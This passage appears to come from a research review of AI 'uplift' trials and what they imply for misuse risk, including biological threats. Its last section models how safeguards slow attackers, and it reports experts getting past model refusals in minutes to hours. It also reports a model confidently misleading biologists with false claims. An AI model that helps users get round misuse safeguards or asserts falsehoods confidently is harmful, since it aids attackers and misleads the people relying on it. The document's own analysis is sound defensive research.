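There is less evidence on how to present answers so that people pick the right one. Bean and colleagues did not test a version that ranked its suggestions. Picking the right answer seems to be difficult. In experiments where people could not discuss the AI's advice, Riedl and Weidmann found that they captured only 21% to 38% of the gain available from always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

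Changing when people see the AI's answer has not solved this. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with doctors. One group used it from the start, while the other first worked on each case with conventional resources. Both groups did better than doctors using only conventional resources, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), but doctors working with the AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

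Interfaces that do more for the user can also backfire. In the DALL-E experiment, having GPT-4 automatically rewrite people's prompts removed much of the benefit of the better model. Pictures carry a similar risk. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) cite research on a skin-condition app whose users tended to fixate on the example images it showed them. In the Active Site trial, uploading photographs did not predict success, although participants chose whether to upload them. No experiment described here randomly assigned images or tools while keeping the model the same, so their effect on uplift is largely unknown.

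### From symptoms to misuse

The negative uplift in the Oxford trial probably does not carry over to misuse. Participants received £2.25 and had nothing at stake. Someone determined to cause harm could put the same problem to several models, return to it the next day and check the answers against other sources, and would probably miss fewer of the models' correct answers. The control group also had an unusually good alternative in the National Health Service, which gives free, well-organized advice on common illnesses. Few harmful tasks have an equivalent. All three chatbots date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models.

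Other differences would make the losses worse. The Oxford participants had every symptom in writing, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice a problem before describing it. The users in these experiments also had no reason to hide their purpose, and the models were trying to help them. A person who conceals what they are doing may have to withhold context that the model needs to give good advice, and a chatbot that interviews its users would make withholding it harder to avoid.

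The effect of the interface seems more likely to carry over to misuse than any particular number from the trial. If a company teaches its chatbot to ask better questions, novices may get more from it on harmful tasks as well as harmless ones, even if its scores on tests of biological knowledge stay the same. An uplift result therefore applies to the product people used in the trial, and a new interface is a reason to test again.

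Individual averages may also be a poor guide when the threat is a group. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that uplift matters for groups and institutions too. They expect most laboratory studies to recruit college students who are already motivated and familiar with AI. Not everyone on a team needs to be good at working with a model. If one person can question it well and another can judge its answers, the team may lose much less than the average participant in a trial where people work alone.

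## Support agents and Kenyan entrepreneurs: gains that fall or rise with skill

None of the biology trials could show clearly whether skilled or unskilled people gain more from a model. Two field studies of AI in business compared the two groups and found opposite patterns. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer support agents at a large software company and found that the weakest agents gained most. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave an AI adviser to owners of small businesses in Kenya. The weaker businesses lost money and the stronger ones probably gained.

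| | Support agents | Kenyan entrepreneurs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020–21 | 2023 |
| People | 5,172 agents, 1,636 of them with AI | 640 owners, 322 of them with AI |
| AI tool | Suggested replies, built on GPT-3 | Adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4 |
| Outcome | Problems solved per hour | Index of revenue and profit |
| Average effect | +15% | Close to zero |
| Weakest group | +36% (bottom fifth) | −8% to −10% (bottom half) |
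| Strongest group | No significant change (top fifth) | About +15%, but uncertain (top half) |

### The support agents

The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. The tool suggested replies and links to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions. Its developer had trained it on past chats, with extra weight on those of top performers. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour with it, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Agents with the tool did about as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six months.

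Managers decided who received the tool and when, so this was not a randomized trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents before and after they got the tool, using agents who did not have it to account for other changes. They also checked whether some agents in the bottom fifth had just had a bad month and would have recovered anyway, and found no strong sign of this.

A later randomized experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found much the same pattern, which makes the pattern more credible. The experiment tested an assistant that diagnosed shoppers' problems and proposed solutions. Weaker agents gained most in speed and customer ratings. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. The top agents in the earlier study had also become slightly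 worse at resolving problems and satisfying customers, but did not slow down.

### The Kenyan entrepreneurs

Otis and colleagues used Facebook to recruit owners of businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen half could ask the AI adviser questions, and it usually replied with three to five suggestions. The others received standard business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers then surveyed both groups about revenue and profit four times over about two months.

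Businesses that started below the median did 0.09 standard deviations worse with the adviser (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). Those above the median did 0.19 better, but the interval runs from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.38. Because the two effects nearly cancel out, the average gain is only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Stronger owners described changes that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Weaker owners turned to generic measures such as discounts or advertising, which about 53% of those with the adviser mentioned, compared with 41% of those without it. These measures reduce profit if they do not bring in enough new customers.

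This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data. In a February 2024 version, they had argued instead that weaker owners asked about harder problems. The published paper's appendix also reports that 55% of stronger owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, so the adviser had moved weaker owners towards something stronger owners were already doing. That does not fit the new explanation well. Perhaps discounts work only for a business that is otherwise well run, or perhaps the harm came from something else.

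### Known answers and mixed advice

The most likely reason for the opposite patterns is that the two tools offered different kinds of help. The support tool passed on answers that had worked before, and it made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. Suppose that an agent's own answers have an average quality of s, the tool's have an average quality of m, and the agent uses the tool's answer in a share c of cases. The agent's average gain is

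c·(m − s).

The gain shrinks as the agent's own skill rises, and reaches zero when the agent is as good as the tool. Above that point, accepting suggestions lowers quality on average. Top agents in the study accepted more suggestions over time, which may explain why the quality of their work fell slightly.

The Kenyan adviser offered a mixture of good and bad ideas for an open-ended problem. Suppose that an owner acts on one suggestion, which raises profit by G if it is good and lowers it by L if it is bad. If the owner picks a good one with probability h, the average gain is

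h·G − (1 − h)·L.

The owner's average gain is positive only if h, the share of the time they choose well, is greater than L/(G + L), where G is the gain from a good suggestion and L is the loss from a bad one. If a good suggestion adds 30% to profit and a bad one takes away 20%, the owner has to choose well more than 40% of the time to benefit. An owner who chooses well 30% of the time loses 5% on average, and one who chooses well 70% of the time gains 15%. Good ideas also have to be carried out well, which would widen the gap.

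*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the Kenya study's researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, similarly distinguishes narrow tasks from open-ended ones. Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School in an interview that people need expertise "as a complement to AI access". Expertise may matter less with newer models, because if a model rarely gives bad advice, even someone who picks suggestions at random will usually pick a good one. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the losses among weaker owners may not carry over to current models.

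### What this would mean for misuse

Neither study involved misuse, so what follows is inference. Novices should gain most from a model on the steps of a harmful project that have a well-documented answer they can copy. Experts should gain little on those steps because they already know the answer. But experts should gain more than novices on steps that require choosing between several plausible approaches, only some of which will work, because they are better at rejecting bad suggestions and carrying out good ones.

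The Active Site laboratory trial loosely fits this distinction. AI probably helped novices follow standard instructions for growing cells, but it did not clearly help them assemble DNA, which required choosing among many materials and several methods. Chance could also explain the difference.

Bad advice would also be harder to detect in a misuse trial than it was in Kenya, where it could reduce a business owner's profits. A novice with a 1% chance of success can lose at most one percentage point, so mixed advice would look like zero uplift among novices even if it had misled many of them. People with some training might succeed 20% of the time without a model, so their success rate could fall further.

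Most serious projects would include both kinds of steps, so experts could still gain more overall, as in the earlier example of planning and practical skill. This would change if models became so reliable that novices no longer had to judge their advice.

### Testing whether two groups respond differently

To find out whether skill changes uplift, researchers estimate the average effect for each skill group (the conditional average effect) and subtract one from the other:

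δ = τ(skilled) − τ(unskilled).

Statisticians call this difference an interaction. In the Kenyan trial it was 0.27 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.48 (p = 0.013).

Skipping this step and comparing significance levels instead is a mistake, because two groups can have nearly the same effect even when only one effect is significant at the 5% level. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns that people often claim an interaction because an effect is significant in one group and not in another. In Kenya, the loss among weaker owners was significant and the gain among stronger owners was not, but the evidence that the groups differ comes from the direct test of δ.

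A model's effects on two groups can differ in size or in sign. If it helps both groups by different amounts, which group gained more can depend on whether the gains are measured as ratios or in percentage points. If it raises one group's success rate and lowers the other's, either scale shows who gained and who lost. A difference in sign is therefore better evidence that uplift depends on the user, but it is harder to establish, because researchers have to show both the gain and the loss. The Kenyan trial showed the loss more convincingly than the gain, so the abstract of the published version says only that high performers "may have benefited".

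### Why interactions need such large trials

The statistician Andrew Gelman's rule of thumb is that estimating an interaction takes 16 times the sample size needed to estimate the average effect, which statisticians call the main effect (blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, 2018).

Suppose that N people take part, half of them experts and half novices, and that half of each group gets the model. Individual results have a standard deviation of σ within each of the four resulting groups. The average effect compares two halves of N/2 people each, so its standard error is

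√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction compares four groups of N/4 people each, and the uncertainty in all four adds up:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average effect's ratio. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up this factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

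The figure of 16 applies when the interaction is half as large as the average effect, as when a model adds 15 points for novices and 25 for experts. Gelman's 2023 explanation includes other cases. If the gains are 10 and 30 points, the interaction equals the average effect, and the trial needs four times as many people as it would to detect the average effect. If the gains are 0 and 40, it needs no extra people.

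The Kenyan results fit this arithmetic. The interval for the interaction is 0.42 wide, nearly twice the 0.22 for the average effect. The trial could still detect the interaction because it was about five times as large as the average effect. The average was close to zero because the two groups' effects had opposite signs.

A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. Estimates of that interaction that do reach significance will, on average, be more than three times too large, because only overestimates are large enough to be significant. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% would take 16 times as many participants. For the Active Site trial, which had 153, that would mean about 2,450 participants and, at the same cost per person, around $30 million.

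A shortage of experts makes this worse. If only one participant in ten is an expert, the trial needs about 2.8 times as many people to measure the interaction as precisely as a trial with equal groups.

### Searching many subgroups

A researcher who finds no average effect can always look for a subgroup in which the model seemed to work. Independent tests on 20 traits at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one result that looks significant, even if the model's effect does not vary. Data Colada invented the example of a researcher who gets a disappointing result, splits the participants by their fathers' age and reaches p = 0.048.

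The Kenyan study also showed no clear average effect and a striking difference between subgroups. Its subgroup finding is more trustworthy because, before the follow-up surveys, Otis and colleagues registered their plan to test whether the effect varied with prior performance. They planned to test only two other traits, gender and previous use of ChatGPT, and neither clearly changed the effect. After correction for all three tests, the p-value for prior performance was 0.03. This is reasonable evidence, but the p-value is above the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on its exact size.

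### Applying a trial to a different population

Once a trial has measured the effect in each group, a researcher can reweight the results by each group's share of a new population. The Kenyan trial had equal numbers of weaker and stronger businesses, so its average was

0.5 × (−0.09) + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.05.

The same calculation gives −0.03 for a town where 80% of businesses are weak and 0.16 for one where 90% are strong. The average is positive only if about a third or more of the businesses are strong.

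The same method would let a researcher apply a misuse trial's results to a threat population, the people who might attempt the harm, but it cannot make up for a small sample. Suppose 10 of a trial's 200 participants have doctorates, compared with half of the threat population. Each of those 10 people then has to count ten times as much as in the original trial. The reweighted result is only about as precise as a trial of 38 people drawn from the threat population, and one unusual expert could change it considerably.

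The researcher also needs to know the mix of people in the threat population, which AI may change. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined records of 12.8 million new Chinese firms and found that more people started businesses after ChatGPT's release. Small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the whole increase. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) also found that more people started ventures alone, without a matching rise in high-quality ventures. Neither study was a randomized trial, and starting a business is very different from attempting a crime. But if models similarly encourage more novices to attempt harm, weights based on past attackers would underrepresent novices.

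Reweighting fails when the trial had no participants like the people of concern. If no participant had a doctorate, there is no result to weight for people with doctorates. Suppose a trial tested only novices, but 30% of the threat population are trained specialists, who succeed 20% of the time without a model. With a model, their success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, a change of between −20 and +80 percentage points. The specialists could therefore add anything from −6 to +24 points to the population's average uplift, and recruiting more novices would not narrow that range.

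The same problem arises if participants have the same degrees as the threat population but differ in patience, money or willingness to take risks. Weighting by education would not correct for those differences.

To fill such a gap, a researcher has to assume how uplift changes with skill. Extending the trend among the support agents would lead them to predict little or no uplift for specialists, while extending the Kenyan trend would lead them to predict that specialists gain more than anyone in the trial.

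## Experienced programmers and misled biologists: when AI help lowers performance

The best support agents gained little or nothing from AI, and a trial of expert programmers found that AI can lower skilled people's performance. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe METR's trial of 16 open-source developers. The developers worked on large, well-known projects to which they had contributed for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

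Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task, so each developer served as their own comparison. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

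Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%.

The raw times differed by 34%, but the tasks assigned to the AI condition by coin toss happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% figure is adjusted for this.

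### Why the developers slowed down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which presumably led them to use it on tasks they would have finished sooner alone. They knew their projects extremely well, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were also large and complicated, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI's code was often unreliable, so developers accepted less than 44% of it, and most reported making major changes to clean it up. The AI also lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the projects.

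These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to test each one properly. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, although only 44% of the developers had used it before. Developers with prior experience slowed down by a similar amount, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The result may not apply to other programmers, or even to the same programmers on unfamiliar projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an independent reanalysis, estimates how much the result could differ in another setting. It borrows figures for the typical variation between trials from medicine and economics, where repeated trials of similar treatments often disagree. It puts the chance that the tools of early 2025 slowed developers on average at between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. If trials vary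 as much as they do in economics, another trial could plausibly have found that tasks took anywhere from less than half as long to nearly three times as long with AI. Most of that range comes from the borrowed figures, since a single trial cannot show how much trials differ. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to treat the 19% slowdown as a fact about the models.

### Developers who would not work without AI

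METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code, which can do much of a programming task on their own. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The intervals around both estimates include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

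METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would shorten 60 of them by 10% and the other 40 by 60%, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer keeps the 40 tasks on which AI helps most out of a trial, even a perfectly randomized trial of the rest will show a saving of only 10%.

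The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is therefore not a clean measure of how much the tools improved. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, the others chose different tasks, and people who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR still believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, which is the most reasonable reading of the evidence.

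### Where the evidence stands in late 2026

METR has not produced a reliable estimate of how much current tools speed up experienced developers. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for extra work that is quick but unimportant, such as building an interactive display of their data. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

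METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer experiment that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In this pilot, people spent eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared only these two models, so it cannot show how either compares with no AI.

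METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at a company full of highly skilled users. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment makes a general slowdown among experts look even less likely today, although it was not a randomized comparison.

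### Biologists misled about a new risk

In METR's trial, AI slowed people down. In a much smaller trial, it may have led participants to the wrong answer. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tested 12 people with graduate training in biology shortly before the publication of a report warning that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. These are hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. None of the participants knew about the report. Esvelt gave them an hour to predict what would happen if somebody created and released mirror bacteria.

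Ten participants had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two had only web search. Language models graded the answers against a marking scheme based on the report. The Claude users averaged 28.5 out of 100, the other two averaged 43.5, and an old magazine article on a related subject scored 36. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and it would have disappeared if one of the two people without Claude had scored 30 points lower.

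The conversations are more informative than the averages. Claude often asserted that the organism could not grow, and most participants seem to have accepted this. They then overlooked several reasons to think it could. Their training did not help them catch the error, because the false claim was plausible and the right answer was unusual. Most of the report's authors had also doubted at first that the danger was real.

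Esvelt, one of those authors, then questioned the same model. He tried not to give away the answer, but kept asking for examples and asking the model to reconsider its claims, whether right or wrong. After 15 minutes, its summary scored 80. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored only 5 when he questioned it similarly. The user made a large difference with Sonnet, but even an informed user got very little from Haiku.

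The score of 80 shows what the model could produce for someone who knew which claims to doubt. It doesn't measure uplift, because Esvelt already knew the answer, and he acknowledges that he may have unintentionally given the model hints. He proposes classifying models by the least knowledgeable person who can get a correct account of a new threat from them, so any statement of what a model can do must specify a user. The categories run from an expert who already knows of the threat, to an expert who does not, to an untrained person.

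### A business case chosen to defeat GPT-4

An experiment with management consultants had already shown that the same people could gain from AI on one task and lose on another. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

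On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing product ideas, it made consultants faster and raised the quality of their work by about 40%. The researchers chose another task, a business case, because GPT-4 would get it wrong. Solving it required combining figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right recommendation, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

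The consultants with GPT-4 also finished the business case sooner, and graders rated their recommendations more highly, according to the review *AI and jobs* (2025). Graders in a misuse trial could similarly overrate written plans if their marking scheme rewards detail and clear writing more than whether the plan would work.

Because the researchers picked a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, the result shows that this kind of loss can happen, but not how often. A current model would probably get the same case right. The more lasting problem is that users cannot easily tell which tasks a model will get wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well, because it may answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks much the same.

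### Believing wrong answers

People with access to a model can always ignore it, so if they knew exactly when to do so, access would rarely make their work worse. Negative uplift usually means that people have misjudged when to use the model or when to believe it. Slower work can be an exception, because some people accept a delay in return for less effort, as a few of METR's developers did.

In the simplest case, a user accepts a false answer. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers, some with an AI assistant. People working alone caught 36.7% of the AI's mistakes, and people with an assistant caught 20.6%. Overall scores were similar, at 62.5% alone and 61.7% or 64.5% with the two assistants tested, because the assistants helped when the answer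 being checked was right.

Novices are the most easily misled by wrong answers because they have little knowledge to check them against. Experts can be misled when a question falls outside what they know, as it did for Esvelt's biologists. They may then be at more risk than novices if their general training makes them feel able to judge the answer.

### Checking and correcting

A user who catches every mistake can still lose time. Suppose that a task takes t minutes without AI. With AI, the user spends c minutes on writing prompts, waiting and checking, and gets a usable result with probability p. If the result is unusable, the user has to do the task alone after all. The average time is then

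c + (1 − p)·t,

and AI saves time only if c is less than p·t.

If a model succeeds 40% of the time and takes 30 minutes to prompt and check, an expert who could do the task alone in an hour will average 66 minutes with AI, a tenth longer, because they must still do the task themselves when the model fails. A beginner who would need five hours alone will average three and a half. The slowdown is therefore greatest for experts doing work they already do quickly, which fits METR's finding that developers slowed down most on familiar tasks. The beginner saves this much time only if they can check the result in the same half hour, which is often unrealistic.

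Sometimes someone other than the AI's user checks its output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that AI agents raised the amount of code programmers produced by 20% to 30%. The companies did not clearly complete more projects or other planned work, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewing the code took longer, and more of it needed revision. A trial that timed only the people writing the code would miss these delays. A group planning an attack could face similar delays if its least experienced members used AI to produce drafts that its one expert had to correct.

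### Leaving better sources

Using a model leaves less time for other activities and sources. METR's screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time reading, searching for information and writing code. Esvelt's participants could search the web as well as use Claude, yet on average they scored lower than a single magazine article did. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, AI users did slightly worse than others on one virology task. This may be another example, because everyone already had the key paper.

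None of these studies shows that people would have done better with the other source, but people do have the most to lose from relying on AI when they have something better available, such as a good reference book, an experienced colleague or their own knowledge. A novice who would otherwise be reading unreliable websites gives up very little by using AI instead.

Relying on a model may also make people less able to work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. If this also holds for longer and more serious projects, a person who loses access to a model halfway through could end up worse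 off than if they had never used it.

### Confidence that stops the search

A model can also do harm by making people stop too early. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 people faced difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. They could always decline to answer. With AI, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9% (Constantin, 2026, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*). Participants' confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people more careful, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

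Agreement between a person and a model can create false confidence too. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports Massachusetts Institute of Technology research finding that people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Suppose an article makes someone 70% sure of a conclusion they had thought 50% likely. A second, independent source of equal strength should make them about 84% sure. But if the second source is a model drawing on the same article, they should still be 70% sure.

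This mechanism matters most in work where failure doesn't show early. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, but Esvelt's biologists could not test their predictions within the hour. Someone planning an attack, whatever their training, may also discover a mistake only when the attempt fails. People who patiently look for contrary evidence, or who have a colleague willing to argue with them, are less vulnerable.

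### What negative uplift means for risk

Negative uplift, where a model makes attackers worse at their work, makes everyone else safer only if the people it hinders are the ones who might otherwise have succeeded. An average effect near zero can combine gains for some users with losses for others, as it did among businesses in Kenya, where the weaker ones lost money.

Averages are especially misleading when a plan has to reach a certain standard to work. Suppose a workable plan needs a score of 70 out of 100, and ten people would each score 30 without a model. The model misleads nine of them, whose scores fall to 20, and helps the tenth, whose score rises to 90. The average falls from 30 to 27, but the number of workable plans rises from none to one.

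To benefit from a model that misleads almost everyone else, a person has to be able to reject its mistakes without already knowing the useful information it can provide. Esvelt could reject the mistakes, but he had nothing to gain because he already knew the answer. Many people fall between him and the biologists he tested, because recognizing a bad answer is often easier than finding a good one. A chemist who can't devise a method may still see at once that a proposed one cannot work, and could therefore gain a good deal from the model.

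Losses caused by a model's mistakes can also disappear quickly. AI appeared to slow down the developers who took part in both of METR's trials, but within about a year it was probably speeding them up.

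## Safeguards, persistence and time: a model of who gives up

A model's mistakes limit uplift by accident. Developers also limit it deliberately with safeguards, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering those requests out, and banning users who keep making them. Safeguards make uplift depend more on the user, because people differ in how quickly they can get past a refusal and how long they keep trying before giving up.

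NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, attributes misuse risk partly to attackers' "motivations, resources, and constraints". It also warns that developers may be unable to simulate the time and expertise a real attacker has. The uplift model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* is the best-developed attempt to quantify these traits.

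### From hours to risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count an attempt only if the person works on it for more than two weeks.

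Their uplift model assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how long the work takes. A curve p(t) gives the chance that someone who invests t hours will succeed, and a second curve f(t) describes how many hours people are willing to invest. The yearly risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each success. The integral is the chance that an average attempt succeeds. The developer calculates R with no AI model, with an unprotected one and with a protected one, using a different p(t) each time. The uplift from the protected model is

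U = R(protected) − R(none).

(The paper's formula for R(none) contains the curve for the unprotected model, evidently a misprint.)

The curve for the protected model comes from shifting the unprotected one. Suppose that a novice using the unprotected model makes Q harmful requests per hour, so that r requests take r/Q hours, and that safeguards add E(r) hours to the work. Then

p(protected, r/Q + E(r)) = p(unprotected, r/Q).

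With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. If 80 requests would have taken 80 hours and safeguards add 60 hours, the novice is as likely to succeed after 140 hours as they would have been after 80 without them.

To estimate E, the developer hires a red team to attack its safeguards and records how many harmful requests the team gets answered over time. It also runs a separate test to estimate how many hours a banned user would lose, and adds those hours to the total.

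### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| How long people will keep trying, f(t) | Expert judgment |
| Attempts per year, a | Expert judgment |
| Damage per success, D | Expert judgment |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgment |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Expert judgment, using tests of the model |
| Requests per hour, Q | Expert judgment, using tests of the model |
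| Hours that safeguards add, E(r) | Red-team results, extrapolated |

Only the last input is measured fairly directly, and the people measured are specialists rather than would-be attackers. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more capable than a typical novice, so that the estimate errs towards overstating risk. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and accept that some of its assumptions are false.

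Some of the guesses matter less than others. The share of the added risk that safeguards remove is

[R(unprotected) − R(protected)] / [R(unprotected) − R(none)],

and a and D cancel out of it. A developer can therefore compare two sets of safeguards without knowing how many attacks to expect, although it cannot show that the total risk is below a threshold. The guess about persistence does not cancel.

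### The same safeguards in two populations

In an invented example, a harmful task takes 200 hours without AI, 80 hours with an unprotected model and 140 hours with a protected one. Anyone who works the required hours succeeds. The share of people willing to work at least t hours is exp(−t/m), where m is the average number of hours people are willing to work. About 2% of those still working give up each hour if m is 50, and about 0.5% if m is 200.

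| | Less persistent (m = 50) | More persistent (m = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Finish without AI | 1.8% | 36.8% |
| Finish with the unprotected model | 20.2% | 67.0% |
| Finish with the protected model | 6.1% | 49.7% |
| Share of added attempts that safeguards remove | 77% | 57% |

With these numbers, the share removed simplifies to

1 / (1 + exp(−60/m)).

The share of the model's uplift that safeguards remove approaches 100% when people give up very quickly. It never falls below 50%, however persistent they are, because the safeguards add back 60 of the 120 hours the model saved.

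In absolute numbers, though, the safeguards stop more people from finishing when the population is more persistent, about 17 in every 100 compared with about 14. But they also leave more uplift in the more persistent population, about 13 percentage points compared with 4. A developer who assumed an m of 50 when it was actually 200 would underestimate the remaining uplift by a factor of three.

The exponential curve is only a convenience. Real people may keep going because of the effort they have already put in, or find an hour of refusals more discouraging than an hour of ordinary work. They may also change their approach. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the model is protected, but in RAND's exercise, people whose model refused went back to search engines.

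### Skill at getting past safeguards

The example gives everyone the same 60-hour delay, which is unrealistic. If a user needs E hours to get past the safeguards, up to 120, the share of added attempts removed is

(1 − exp(−E/m)) / (1 − exp(−120/m)).

For people who need only 10 hours, the safeguards remove 20% of the added attempts in the less persistent population and 11% in the more persistent one. For people who need 120 hours or more, they remove all of the added attempts, because working without the model is at least as quick.

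Knowing the subject can also shorten the delay. An expert who needs answers to 10 questions faces fewer refusals than a novice who needs answers to 80, even if the expert is no better at getting past each one.

It also matters whether the skilled people are the persistent ones. Suppose half of a population has an m of 50 and the other half an m of 200. The average delay is 60 hours in each row below.

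| Who faces which delay | Share of added attempts removed |
|---|---|
| 60 hours for everyone | 65% |
| 10 or 110 hours, unrelated to persistence | 55% |
| 10 hours for the persistent half, 110 for the rest | 44% |
| 110 hours for the persistent half, 10 for the rest | 66% |

A developer who knew only the average delay could be wrong by 20 percentage points. The correlation seems most likely to run in the direction of the 44% case, because people who keep trying get more practice, but nobody seems to have measured it.

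### How much effort it now takes

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute compares two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours to defeat the second's. The institute had found a workaround for a wide range of harmful requests in every system it had tested.

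This is a large improvement, but seven hours is short compared with a serious project. In the invented example, a seven-hour delay removes only 14% of the added attempts in the less persistent population and 8% in the more persistent one. A ten-minute delay removes less than 1%. Safeguards like these would therefore mainly reduce attempts by people who cannot bypass them as quickly as the expert. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, but does not estimate how long. However, most novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards on models from the first half of 2025.

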